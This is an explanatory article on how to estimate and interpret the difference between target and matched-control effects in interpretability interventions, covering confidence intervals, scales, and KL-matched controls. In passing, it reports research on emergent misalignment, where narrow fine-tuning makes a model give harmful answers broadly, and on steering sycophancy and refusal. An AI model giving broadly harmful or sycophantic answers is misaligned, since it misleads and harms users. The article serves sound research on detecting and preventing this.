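# Specificity claims in interpretability: estimating a difference of effects and reading its confidence interval

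## What is a specificity claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside a model and records how the model's behaviour changes. A specificity claim is the claim that the behaviour changed because of a particular property of the altered component, for example that it carries information about geography, and that altering something else to the same degree would not have had the same result. The second part needs separate evidence, and most of the statistics of specificity claims concerns how to get it.

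### Activations, directions and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers it computes along the way. At each layer, the model holds one long list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its output back to.

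A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a fixed orientation in that space, written as a vector v of length 1. Researchers look for directions because models seem to encode some concepts as directions, with an activation extending further along v when the concept is more strongly present. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings. One common way to find such a direction is to take the average activation when the model shows a trait and subtract the average when it does not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method for personality traits.

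Ablation removes a component. To ablate a direction v, a researcher projects it out, replacing each activation h with h − (h·v)v, which sets the coordinate along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Steering adds a chosen vector, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies both operations to a direction that separates one human language from another, but its ablation sets the coordinate to its average instead of zero.

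Researchers can also intervene during training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and projection during fine-tuning removes a direction, or a small group of directions (a subspace), throughout that training. The model then has to fit the new data without using them. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this method against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Steering during fine-tuning can serve the same purpose by adding the unwanted trait vector, so that the model can fit the data with less of a shift of its own in that direction.

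### Two accounts of one effect

The baseline is the same model on the same inputs without the intervention. Suppose that ablating a direction lowers a model's accuracy on geography questions. The direction may have carried information that the model needed for those questions. Or the ablation may have pushed the activations into a state that later layers cannot process well, in which case any disturbance of that size would have done similar harm. Both explanations predict a drop from baseline, so we cannot tell which is right from the drop alone, however large it is.

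Disturbance alone does change what models do. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines 25 prompts on which a 7-billion-parameter model, Minerva-7B, gave a false answer although it appeared to hold the true one internally. Ablating a random direction changed 7 of the 25 outputs but corrected none, while ablating the direction of the false answer corrected 11. Counting changed outputs instead of corrected answers would therefore have made the random direction appear to have a fair-sized effect.

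The remedy is a matched control, which is an intervention of the same kind and size as the target intervention but without the property that the claim is about. Deciding exactly what has to match is itself difficult. Random directions are the usual choice. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along a direction linked to declining to answer changed how often the model declined, while steering along random directions produced no clear trend as the strength increased, though that control was run only once. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a different negative control, ablating a direction that had failed an earlier check. A change in behaviour under that control would have suggested a generic disturbance. The same logic applies to sets of parameters. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate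 Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model with one that has lost its selected core parameters and one that has lost randomly chosen parameters.

### The difference of effects

The target effect is the change from baseline that the target intervention causes. The control effect is the change that the matched control causes. A specificity claim is about the gap between them, the difference of effects:

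D = target effect − control effect

The sign convention depends on the claimed effect of the intervention. If the claim is that the intervention damages an ability, the effect is baseline accuracy minus accuracy under the intervention. If the claim is that it protects against an unwanted behaviour, the effect is the baseline rate of that behaviour minus its rate under the intervention. In both cases, a positive D favours the claim, and a negative D means that the control had a larger effect than the target.

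In a hypothetical example, a model answers 200 questions once without any intervention, once after we ablate the target direction, and once after we ablate a matched random direction.

| Condition | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 160 | 80% | – |
| Target direction ablated | 124 | 62% | 18 points |
| Matched random direction ablated | 148 | 74% | 6 points |

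D is 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points, or 24 questions out of 200. Someone who saw only the first two rows would attribute all 18 points of damage to the target direction, although a random direction caused 6 points of damage.

Nadaf's experiment is a real example of protection. The baseline model went through the same fine-tuning without the projection, and 27.7% of its answers were broadly misaligned. The rate was 0.0% with the persona subspace projected out and 27.5% with a random subspace of the same number of dimensions projected out. Protection is therefore 27.7 percentage points for the target and 0.2 for the control, so D is 27.5 points.

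### Two designs and the hub problem

All the comparisons so far follow the two-intervention design: a target and a control intervention, with one outcome. Researchers also use a two-task design, in which they apply one intervention and measure it on a target task and on a control task. Four numbers enter the result, since each task needs a score with and without the intervention:

(target-task baseline − target-task score under intervention) − (control-task baseline − control-task score under intervention)

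Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. Suppose the 200 questions above are about geography, and ablating the same target direction also lowers the model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic questions from 90% to 75%. The damage is 18 points on geography and 15 on arithmetic, so the difference is only 3 points.

The same ablation thus looks specific under one design and barely specific under the other. The two results are compatible because the designs make different comparisons. The 12 points support the claim that this direction matters more to geography than a random direction does, while the 3 points are evidence about whether it matters more to geography than to arithmetic.

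The two results typically diverge because of a hub, a component that so many computations pass through that removing it damages nearly everything. *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of an online guide to validity in interpretability, compares a hub to a factory's power line, which is not part of any particular manufacturing process but stops production when cut. A hub easily passes the two-intervention test because ablating a random direction, which is rarely a hub, does far less harm. Researchers need a second task to detect a hub, so *Criterion I3 — Specificity*, from the same guide, calls for the same ablation at equal strength on an unrelated task.

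The two-task design alone cannot rule out that geography answers are easier to disrupt than arithmetic answers. If they are, almost any disturbance would produce a gap between the tasks, and we could learn nothing about the chosen direction from that gap. Testing for this requires a control intervention.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports both comparisons for GPT-2 small, an old, small language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Huang picked the five heads whose removal most harmed a word-copying task on one half of the examples, then measured them on the other half. Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in units called nats. The average drop for the chosen five was 0.412 nats per head, and a drop of that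 size multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 0.66. For heads drawn at random, the average was 0.029 nats per head, and none of 1,000 random sets of five had an average as high as the chosen five.

On the two-task comparison the same heads did much less well. Their average effect on copying exceeded their average effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, which implies an average loss of about 0.27 nats on arithmetic, some two-thirds of the loss on copying. About 8% of the random sets showed a gap at least as large. In a bigger rerun, whose design Huang had committed to beforehand, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and about 27% of random sets reached it. Huang concludes that the heads have a real effect beyond that of matched controls, but that the evidence does not establish an effect specific to copying. (In a smaller relative, DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed both comparisons.)

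The most demanding test combines the designs, as Huang did, and checks whether the gap between tasks is larger under the target intervention than under the control. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) makes this a formal criterion. Ablating the chosen features (learned units of activation) must separate ungrammatical from grammatical sentences, and must do so more than ablating an equal number of random features does.

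Researchers use the term "specificity" in different ways, which makes published claims easy to misread. Barez and colleagues use it for a two-task measure, the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the summed effects on target and control behaviours, and they put the comparison with random components under "necessity". But *The Neuroscience Lens* describes the random-component baseline as the most common specificity control in current practice. Here, D on its own always means the two-intervention difference.

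Each result also holds only relative to the comparison behind it. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a direction in a Llama model clearly beat a random one, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of its effect. Nadaf's D of 27.5 points compares the projection with a random one only on misalignment rates, so it could not reveal the projection's other effects. Besides abolishing broad misalignment, the projection reduced the narrow behaviour that fine-tuning had taught, giving bad advice within one domain, from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale of adherence. Nadaf adds that both measures come from the same alignment ratings, so the second collapse is not independent evidence of a wider loss. The D still supports the claim that this subspace, unlike the random one, matters for broad misalignment to form, but not that it matters only for that.

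Even a clean two-task result can mislead about what a component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip of an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time, checking whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors, which are hubs, stopped all three games. Removing certain others stopped only one game, which would make them "Donkey Kong transistors" by the two-task logic. But these transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is dedicated to a particular game. The experiment established that one game depended on them and the two others did not, but a fourth game might also have depended on them.

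### What a 95% confidence interval is

The 12-point estimate in the example comes from one set of 200 questions. Another 200 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure, perhaps 9 or 14. The true D is the value the estimate would approach as the number of such questions grew without limit. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this variation. The calculation depends on how the study collected its data, but "95%" always means that if researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the calculation's assumptions held.

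The 95% therefore describes the procedure, not any single interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a published interval either contains the true value or does not, and that it is a mistake to say it does so with 95% probability. A Bayesian credible interval can be read that way, but it requires a further assumption about which effect sizes were plausible before the study. There is also not a 95% chance that a later estimate will fall inside the interval. Under ideal conditions, the chance is 83% for a second study of the same precision. Values near the estimate fit the data better than values near the edges of the interval, and values just outside it are not refuted.

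These misreadings are common among professionals who use intervals. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and teachers of statistics, and found widespread misunderstanding in every group. Reporting intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors, but error rates stayed high.

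A specificity claim requires a confidence interval for D. An interval for the target effect alone shows how precisely a study measured the fall from baseline, but both rival accounts predict that fall. An interval also reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Huang computed the 95% interval for the average effect of the five heads, 0.353 to 0.474 nats, by resampling the 100 held-out test examples. This interval does not account for the possibility that a different split of the examples would have led Huang to choose other heads.

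## Why subtract the control's effect, and what can the subtraction hide?

Researchers often argue for specificity without calculating D, so they never compare the target effect with the control effect. Instead, they test each effect against zero and conclude that the target intervention is specific because only its effect is statistically significant. By the usual convention, an effect is significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which normally corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

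### Comparing significance levels

The statistician Andrew Gelman illustrates the problem in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, and he and Hal Stern made the same argument in a 2006 article. In his example, one experiment gives an estimate of 25 and another gives 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies across repetitions of a study, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If these estimates were points of damage from a target and a control intervention, the target's interval would run from about 5 to 45 and the control's from about −10 to 30, so only the target effect would be significant.

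The estimate of D, the difference between the two effects, is 15. Its standard error is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, because the variances (squared standard errors) of two independent estimates add when we subtract one from the other. The 95% interval for D therefore runs from about −13 to 43. These data are compatible with no difference, and even with a control that does more damage than the target.

The same problem can arise when p-values are far from 0.05. In another post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. The estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

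Counts of right and wrong answers behave the same way. Vanhove (2014), in *Assessing differences of significance*, gives an example with two groups of 120 people who answer yes or no. In the first group, yes answers fall from 35 out of 60 under one condition to 20 out of 60 under the other (p = 0.006). In the second group, they fall from 30 to 23 out of 60 (p = 0.20). A direct test of whether the two falls differ gives p = 0.29.

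The error is common in neuroscience, where many experiments have the same structure as an ablation study. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 papers from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers could have made the error when comparing two effects. Of these papers, 78 tested the difference, and 79 made the error at least once by comparing significance levels instead. In a further 120 papers on cellular and molecular neuroscience, the reviewers found at least 25 with the error and none with the correct analysis. Most of the mistakes in the main sample came from comparing an experimental condition with a control condition such as a placebo or a sham procedure. Others directly concerned specificity, as in an invented example where damage to one brain area significantly impairs rats' spatial memory,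 damage to two neighbouring areas has no significant effect, and the researchers infer a specific role for the first area.

Some of these papers still reached correct conclusions. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues judged that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the cases, but they could not tell for the rest.

Whether researchers make this mistake may depend partly on their usual software. In *Can we be confident in our statistics?*, Baguley surveyed 40 psychology articles and found the mistake in 12% of those that compared differences between group means and 57% of those that compared correlations. The standard analysis for group means tests the interaction by default, but researchers comparing correlations have to find the right test themselves.

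Checking whether the two intervals overlap is not a substitute either. Intervals that do not overlap indicate a real difference, but Baguley warns that overlapping intervals do not rule one out. If the estimates are 30 and 0, each with a standard error of 10, the separate intervals overlap between about 10 and 20, yet the interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 58 and excludes zero.

### What subtraction costs

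Subtracting the control effect also adds the control's noise to the estimate. *Slamming the sham* (Gelman and Vákár, 2019) points out that the variance doubles if both effects have the same standard error, which makes the interval about 40% wider. If the control's true effect is zero, the target effect alone is just as unbiased and more precise.

Their main example comes from experiments in the 1980s on whether magnetic fields change the flow of calcium out of chick brain tissue. Blackman and colleagues ran 38 experiments at frequencies from 1 to 510 Hz, and repeated each one as a sham with the field switched off. The sham effects averaged 0.01 and varied no more than chance would predict. At 30 Hz, the estimated effect of real exposure was 0.107 with a standard error of 0.035, which is clearly significant. Subtracting the sham effect lowered the estimate to 0.074 and raised the standard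 error to 0.047, so the result was no longer significant. The effect at 15 Hz remained significant after subtraction, at 0.160 with a standard error of 0.054.

Blackman and colleagues then sorted the frequencies by p-value and speculated about physical mechanisms for the pattern. A national magazine reported the puzzle of why 15 Hz had a strong effect and 30 Hz a weak one. But the two subtracted effects differ by 0.086, with a standard error of 0.072, so the difference may be due to chance.

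As a compromise, Gelman and Vákár propose a statistical model that estimates from all the experiments how large the sham effects tend to be and subtracts only part of each one. It works best with many pairs of experiments and depends heavily on prior assumptions when there are only a few. Specificity claims also have a more basic reason for subtracting the full control effect. In the chick experiments, the sham checked for bias in an estimate of something else, whereas the claim that a direction matters more than a matched random direction is about the difference itself. We therefore cannot drop the control unless we already know that its effect is zero.

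### Control interventions have effects

Switching off a magnetic field leaves nothing that could affect the tissue, but adding a random vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, sometimes greatly.

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, steered three models that read chest X-rays and asked each whether the patient had pneumonia. They built one steering vector from statements about pneumonia and another from X-rays of patients with and without it. They built a third, intended as a control, from prompts phrased as "yes" or "no" answers. They also tried 20 random vectors for each model and type of steering, at the same layer and strength. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the pneumonia cases and raises few false alarms. In one model,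 CheXOne, the scores for all three non-random vectors fell within or near the range of the random ones.

In another model, MedGemma, the pneumonia-text vector did beat the random vectors, raising F1 from 0.576 to 0.868, but the yes/no vector raised it to 0.873. D is therefore clearly positive with a random vector as the control and about −0.004 with the yes/no vector. In a third model, NV-Reason, the pneumonia-text vector raised F1 from 0.769 to 0.862 after the researchers had chosen a suitable cut-off score for each condition. The yes/no vector raised it to 0.798, so the control produced nearly a third of that gain.

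Results can differ just as much between models when the method stays the same. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied function vectors, which push a model towards performing a particular task. To make one, researchers average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate the task. Shih and colleagues gave each model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so they no longer demonstrated the task, and then added the function vector. They measured how much this raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, and divided the average gain by the gain from a reference intervention, which copied in activations from an unshuffled prompt at every remaining layer. A score of 1 means the average gain from the vector equalled the gain from the reference.

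They compared the function vector with four other directions, all scaled to the same length, on 64 prompts per model:

| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 [0.384, 0.720] | 0.824 [0.596, 1.084] |
| Function vector for the other task | 0.665 [0.505, 0.841] | −0.028 [−0.269, 0.192] |
| Shuffled-to-unshuffled change, same prompt | 0.612 [0.391, 0.856] | −0.101 [−0.325, 0.094] |
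| Shuffled-to-unshuffled change, average of other prompts | 0.613 [0.332, 0.933] | 0.085 [−0.085, 0.244] |
| Random direction | 0.175 [0.090, 0.270] | −0.316 [−0.501, −0.174] |

In Llama, no other direction tested worked nearly as well as the correct function vector. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well, including the function vector for a different task. If Shih and colleagues had used only the random direction as a control, Qwen would also have appeared to show a specific effect, with a D of about 0.37. With the other task's vector as the control, D is about −0.12.

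### A positive D without a target effect

In the two-intervention design, the baseline appears in both effects and cancels out. For damage,

D = (baseline − target score) − (baseline − control score) = control score − target score

In the earlier geography example, D is 74 − 62 = 12 points. It would still be 12 points if the baseline had been 62% instead of 80%, but then ablating the target direction would have had no effect, and ablating the random one would have raised accuracy by 12 points. D is the same in both cases, so we have to look at the target effect separately.

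In Llama, the random-direction control pushed the model away from the right answer. Its effect was −0.316, so subtracting it gives a D of 1.140, more than a quarter of which comes from the control. The function vector also had a large effect of its own, so the conclusion that it outperformed the random direction holds, but 1.140 is too high as a measure of its strength. Shih and colleagues tried only one random direction per model, and the interval around −0.316 reflects variation between prompts, not between random directions. Another random direction might have had no effect.

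When the target and control effects have opposite signs, D can be significant even if neither effect is. Suppose the target effect is 15 and the control effect is −15, each with a standard error of 10. Both confidence intervals include zero, but D is 30 with a standard error of 14.1, so its interval excludes zero. Baguley gives a similar example with correlations of 0.50 and −0.50, in samples so small that neither differs significantly from zero, although they differ significantly from each other. A claim of specific damage or protection therefore needs both a target effect in the claimed direction and a positive D, and this joint requirement belongs in the decision rule.

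### Scales, floors and ceilings

In the two-task design, the two tasks usually have different baselines, so the choice of scale can determine which effect is larger. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 60% to 48% on geography questions and from 90% to 80% on arithmetic questions. Accuracy falls more in geography, by 12 percentage points compared with 10, but the error rate doubles in arithmetic, from 10% to 20%, and rises by less than a third in geography, from 40% to 52%.

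The log-odds scale measures the change in this second way. The odds are the probability of a right answer, p, divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Task | Accuracy | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 60% → 48% | 12 | 0.49 |
| Arithmetic | 90% → 80% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Geography minus arithmetic | – | 2 | about −0.3 |

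The ablation appears to affect geography more on one scale and arithmetic more on the other. Neither scale is right in general. Percentage points measure how many answers the model lost. Log-odds suit claims about an underlying tendency, assuming that a fall from 90% to 80% takes a larger change in that tendency than a fall from 55% to 45%. They also give a lot of weight to a few answers near the ends of the scale. A fall from 199 to 197 correct answers out of 200 is a loss of 1.11 in log-odds, more than the 0.90 for a fall from 160 to 124. If the sign of a two-task result depends on the scale, the data do not show which task the ablation affected more.

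The two-intervention design avoids this reversal because both effects share a baseline and an outcome. D is therefore the difference between the control score of 74% and the target score of 62%, and any scale that rises with accuracy keeps those scores in the same order. In log-odds, D is 0.56, which is still positive but is no longer a difference in percentage points.

This protection covers only the same score on a different scale. Switching to a different outcome can still reverse the order. For example, one intervention might reduce accuracy more by flipping many answers that the model had barely preferred, while another flips few answers but reduces average log-probability more because it makes the correct answers much less probable. In the radiology study, changing the outcome removed the target effect altogether. MedGemma gained 0.292 in F1 with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for a "yes".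 When Farina and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each condition on separate images, the model scored 0.891 without steering and 0.885 with the pneumonia-text vector. They concluded that steering had mostly shifted the scores relative to the cut-off and had not improved the diagnosis.

Floors and ceilings distort both designs. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25% right. If the target and random ablations are both strong enough to reduce it to guessing, D will be close to zero, even if the target ablation would have done far more damage than the random one at a lower strength. In Nadaf's projection experiment, the floor was zero. Removing the persona subspace reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.0%, so an even more protective intervention would have produced the same D of 27.5 points. Log-odds would not help, because they are infinite at 0% and 100%.

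A ceiling can also make an intervention look specific in the two-task design. If the control task is so easy that the model strongly prefers the right answer to every question, an ablation may weaken those preferences without changing any answers. Only the harder target task then appears affected. Measuring log-probabilities instead of accuracy can reveal the weakened preferences. The reference intervention of Shih and colleagues produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models, so accuracy was the same, but its average effect on the log-probability margin between the right answer and the alternative was 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 nats in Llama.

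### Ratios of effects

Researchers can divide by the control effect instead of subtracting it. In the geography example, they would report that the target did three times as much damage as the control (18 points to 6). But if the random ablation had lowered the score by only one point, or two questions out of 200, the ratio would have been 18. It would have been undefined if the score had not changed, and −18 if the score had improved by one point. In those three cases, D would have been 17, 18 and 19 points.

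The ratio is most unstable when the control effect is close to zero. In Nadaf's experiment, the target protected by 27.7 points, about 139 times the control's 0.2 points. If the control had protected by 0.4 points, the ratio would have halved to about 69, while D would have fallen only from 27.5 to 27.3.

A ratio is safer if its denominator is well away from zero. Shih and colleagues divide their scores by the effect of the reference intervention, not the control's effect. They recalculated the scores on 2,000 random resamples of the prompts, and the average reference effect was positive in every one. Since all conditions within a model share this positive denominator, dividing by it cannot change the sign of D, but it can change comparisons between models. The function vector scored higher in Llama (0.824) than in Qwen (0.544), but multiplying these scores by the reference effects gives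 a smaller gain in Llama (about 2.17 nats) than in Qwen (about 2.40 nats).

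## What must the matched control hold constant?

D depends on the control as much as on the target, as the radiology study showed when it replaced random vectors with a yes/no vector. A property that the target and control share cannot explain a difference between them, so each matched property rules out one rival explanation of the target effect.

| What the control shares with the target | Rival explanation that this excludes |
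|---|---|
| Operation | This kind of edit changes behaviour whatever it acts on |
| Layer and token positions | The model is fragile at this point in its computation |
| Number of dimensions removed | Removing this many dimensions does the harm, whichever they are |
| Vector length | Any push of this length has the same effect |
| Share of activation variance removed | Removing this much of the normal variation does the harm |
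| Off-target KL | Anything that disturbs the model's output this much has the same effect |
| Procedure that built the direction | The procedure yields an equally effective direction even without the right labels |

No control can match the target in every respect, because it would then be the target. Some matches also conflict. For example, two vectors of equal length usually disturb the output by different amounts, so researchers have to decide whether vector length or the size of the disturbance matters for their claim.

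### Two early controls

Today's controls resemble two that researchers developed for probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe may be accurate because the activations encode the property, or because it has memorised each word's label. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced one of the two controls, the control task, to separate these explanations. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it could do only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

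Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the property. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property with amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe, projected out the direction it relied on, and repeated this until a linear probe could no longer recover the property. Then they measured how much worse the model predicted words. Because this procedure can remove many directions, they also removed the same number of random directions from the original activations as a control.

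### Operation, layer and positions

The target and control should undergo the same operation. Setting a coordinate to zero and setting it to its average are both forms of ablation, but they move the activations by different amounts if the average is far from zero. A study that set the target to zero and the control to its average would be comparing two operations as well as two directions.

Matching the layer matters because models are more sensitive to steering at some depths than at others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and refusal. One experiment measured how much steering for one behaviour changed the other six. At each of seven depths, the added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation there. The average side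 effect was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. A control at the wrong layer could therefore have an effect several times too large or too small, even if its length is scaled to the activations at that layer.

The control must also act on the same token positions. An intervention on every token of a prompt has more opportunities to change the answer than one on the last token only, and two interventions with the same total length can distribute it differently across the tokens.

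### Dimensions and variance

When researchers remove a subspace, they usually remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as a control, as in Nadaf's experiment. But activations vary far more along some directions than others, so the two removals can eliminate very different amounts of variation.

The variance of the activations along a direction v is vᵀΣv, where Σ is their covariance matrix. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/d of the total variance, or about 0.024% when d is 4,096. If the target direction carried 5%, ablating it would remove about 200 times as much variance as ablating a random direction does on average. A large D could then arise simply because the model depends on directions along which its activations vary a lot.

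Strictly, variance is the right quantity to match only when the ablation sets the coordinate to its average. If the ablation sets the coordinate to zero, the mean squared distance that the activations move is the variance plus the square of the average. Zeroing two directions with equal variance can therefore move the activations by different amounts.

Researchers can get closer to a variance match by drawing control directions from the part of the space where the activations vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this part by ranking perpendicular directions by their variance. But only a few directions carry a lot of variance, so controls drawn from them will often overlap with a target that also lies among them.

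### Equal length does not mean equal disturbance

For steering, the simplest matched control is a vector of the same length as the target vector. This rules out the explanation that any vector of that length would have had the same effect, but a model may still respond strongly to a vector in one direction and hardly at all to one of equal length in another.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions and is zero if they are identical. Off-target KL uses it to measure how much an intervention changes the model's output on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Researchers run the model on these prompts with and without the intervention, then average the divergence between the two sets of output probabilities.

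For small interventions, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, give the approximation

KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where c is the strength and v the direction. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small movements of the activations. If two directions have length 1 and researchers apply both at strength c, the interventions are equally long, but their KL values differ whenever vᵀFv differs.

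Suppose vᵀFv is 0.08 for the target and 0.02 for a random direction. At strength 2, the KL is ½ × 4 × 0.08 = 0.16 nats for the target and 0.04 for the control. To reach 0.16, the control needs a strength of 4, which makes its vector twice as long as the target's. If the two vectors were the same length, part of D might only reflect that the target disturbs everything the model does more than the control does.

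Matching on KL also changes the meaning of D. If s is the behaviour score and ∇s is its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, a small intervention changes the score by about c(v·∇s). Solving the KL formula for c and substituting it gives

change in s ≈ √(2KL) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

At a fixed KL, the directions with the largest effects are those that change the behaviour a lot relative to how much they disturb the output on unrelated prompts. A positive D at equal KL therefore supports the claim that the target is more efficient than the control, meaning that it changes the behaviour more for the same disturbance on unrelated prompts.

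The match holds only for the prompts and tokens used to measure KL. Luo and colleagues measure KL over 16 tokens on neutral prompts and accept values between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. Raj measures it on the next token only, using 48 prompts about the six other behaviours, and accepts a difference of up to 10% between the control and the target. Two directions that match under one definition may not match under the other. A match at one strength also does not guarantee the same D at another. Luo and colleagues found that KL grew with the square of the strength, as the formula predicts, but that the effect per unit of √KL did not stay constant.

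Ablation is harder to match in this way because a full projection has no strength to adjust. Researchers could search for random directions whose removal produces the right KL. They could also remove more random dimensions until the KL matches, but then the number of dimensions would differ.

### Three control families at equal KL

Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with three families of control directions. They built the vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which takes pairs of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the differences between their activations. They drew 320 directions from each control family and chose the strength of each so that its off-target KL matched the steering vector's.

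- Isotropic directions are completely random, with every orientation equally likely.
- PCA directions are random within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions come from the same pairs as the target, but a coin toss decides for each pair whether to reverse its difference before averaging.

The effect is the change in the gap between the logits (raw output scores) of two fixed answers, averaged over 128 items. It was 4.232 for the target. The table also shows how closely each family aligned with the target, measured by the cosine of the angle between the directions. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

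| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above the target effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.349 | 0 of 320 |
| PCA | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.841 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.115 | 4 of 320 |

The isotropic directions were all nearly perpendicular to the target, as almost any random direction is in a space of several thousand dimensions, because the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√d. Their average effect was still 1.120, or 26.5% of the target effect. The approximation above predicts an average of zero, since a random direction is equally likely to point either way. The 1.120 must therefore come from something the approximation omits, such as a tendency of disturbed activations to raise this score. Subtracting 1.120 from the target effect leaves a D of about 3.11.

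When Luo and colleagues reversed the target vector, the effect was −3.898, almost as large as before but in the opposite direction, so general disturbance does not explain the rest of the effect.

The PCA directions overlapped with the target much more. If the target lay entirely within the eight dimensions, the cosine would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.354. The measured value of 0.338 implies that most of the target lay within them, so this control shares a high-variance region and some orientation with the target.

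### Why scrambled signs preserve the target

Reversing pairs at random erases what the pairs have in common on average, but any single draw leaves a remainder. Suppose all the pair differences were identical. Adding them with random signs would give a vector along the original direction or its exact opposite, usually much shorter than the original. Researchers then scale this remainder up to match the target's length or KL, which restores it to full strength.

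Real pairs are less uniform, and Luo and colleagues derive how much alignment to expect. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the target direction, with length 1. Across random draws, the part of the average that lies along u has a standard deviation equal to the root mean square of dᵢ·u, divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs. The length of the whole average is close to the root mean square of the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, also divided by √n. The cosine is the ratio of the two, so √n cancels and its standard deviation is approximately

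A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Collecting more pairs therefore does not solve the problem. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues also simulated sign-randomised directions for 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, using only models from two related Qwen series. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.440 to 0.921. They recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines with any such control, which requires no further runs of the model.

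The comparison can still be valid despite the overlap. A sign-randomised control tests whether the labels in the pairs matter. It assumes that if they did not, each pair could equally well have had the opposite orientation. But the four draws that beat the target had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93. They show that directions close to the target work about as well as the target, but they provide little evidence about whether an unrelated direction would.

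In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues used eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. Balancing the signs cancels the component that all pairs share, so only the variation between pairs can produce alignment. But the target has only positive signs, so it is no longer one of the possible draws. The comparison therefore cannot be an exact randomisation test, which requires the observed case to be one of the possible outcomes.

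### An easy control or a similar one

Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 directions by their cosine with the target. The last column below shows the target effect of 4.232 minus each group's average effect, which is the D a study would have found using a typical member of that group as its control.

| Average cosine with the target | Average effect | D |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.404 | 7.64 |
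| −0.49 | −0.704 | 4.94 |
| 0.00 | 1.230 | 3.00 |
| 0.12 | 2.305 | 1.93 |
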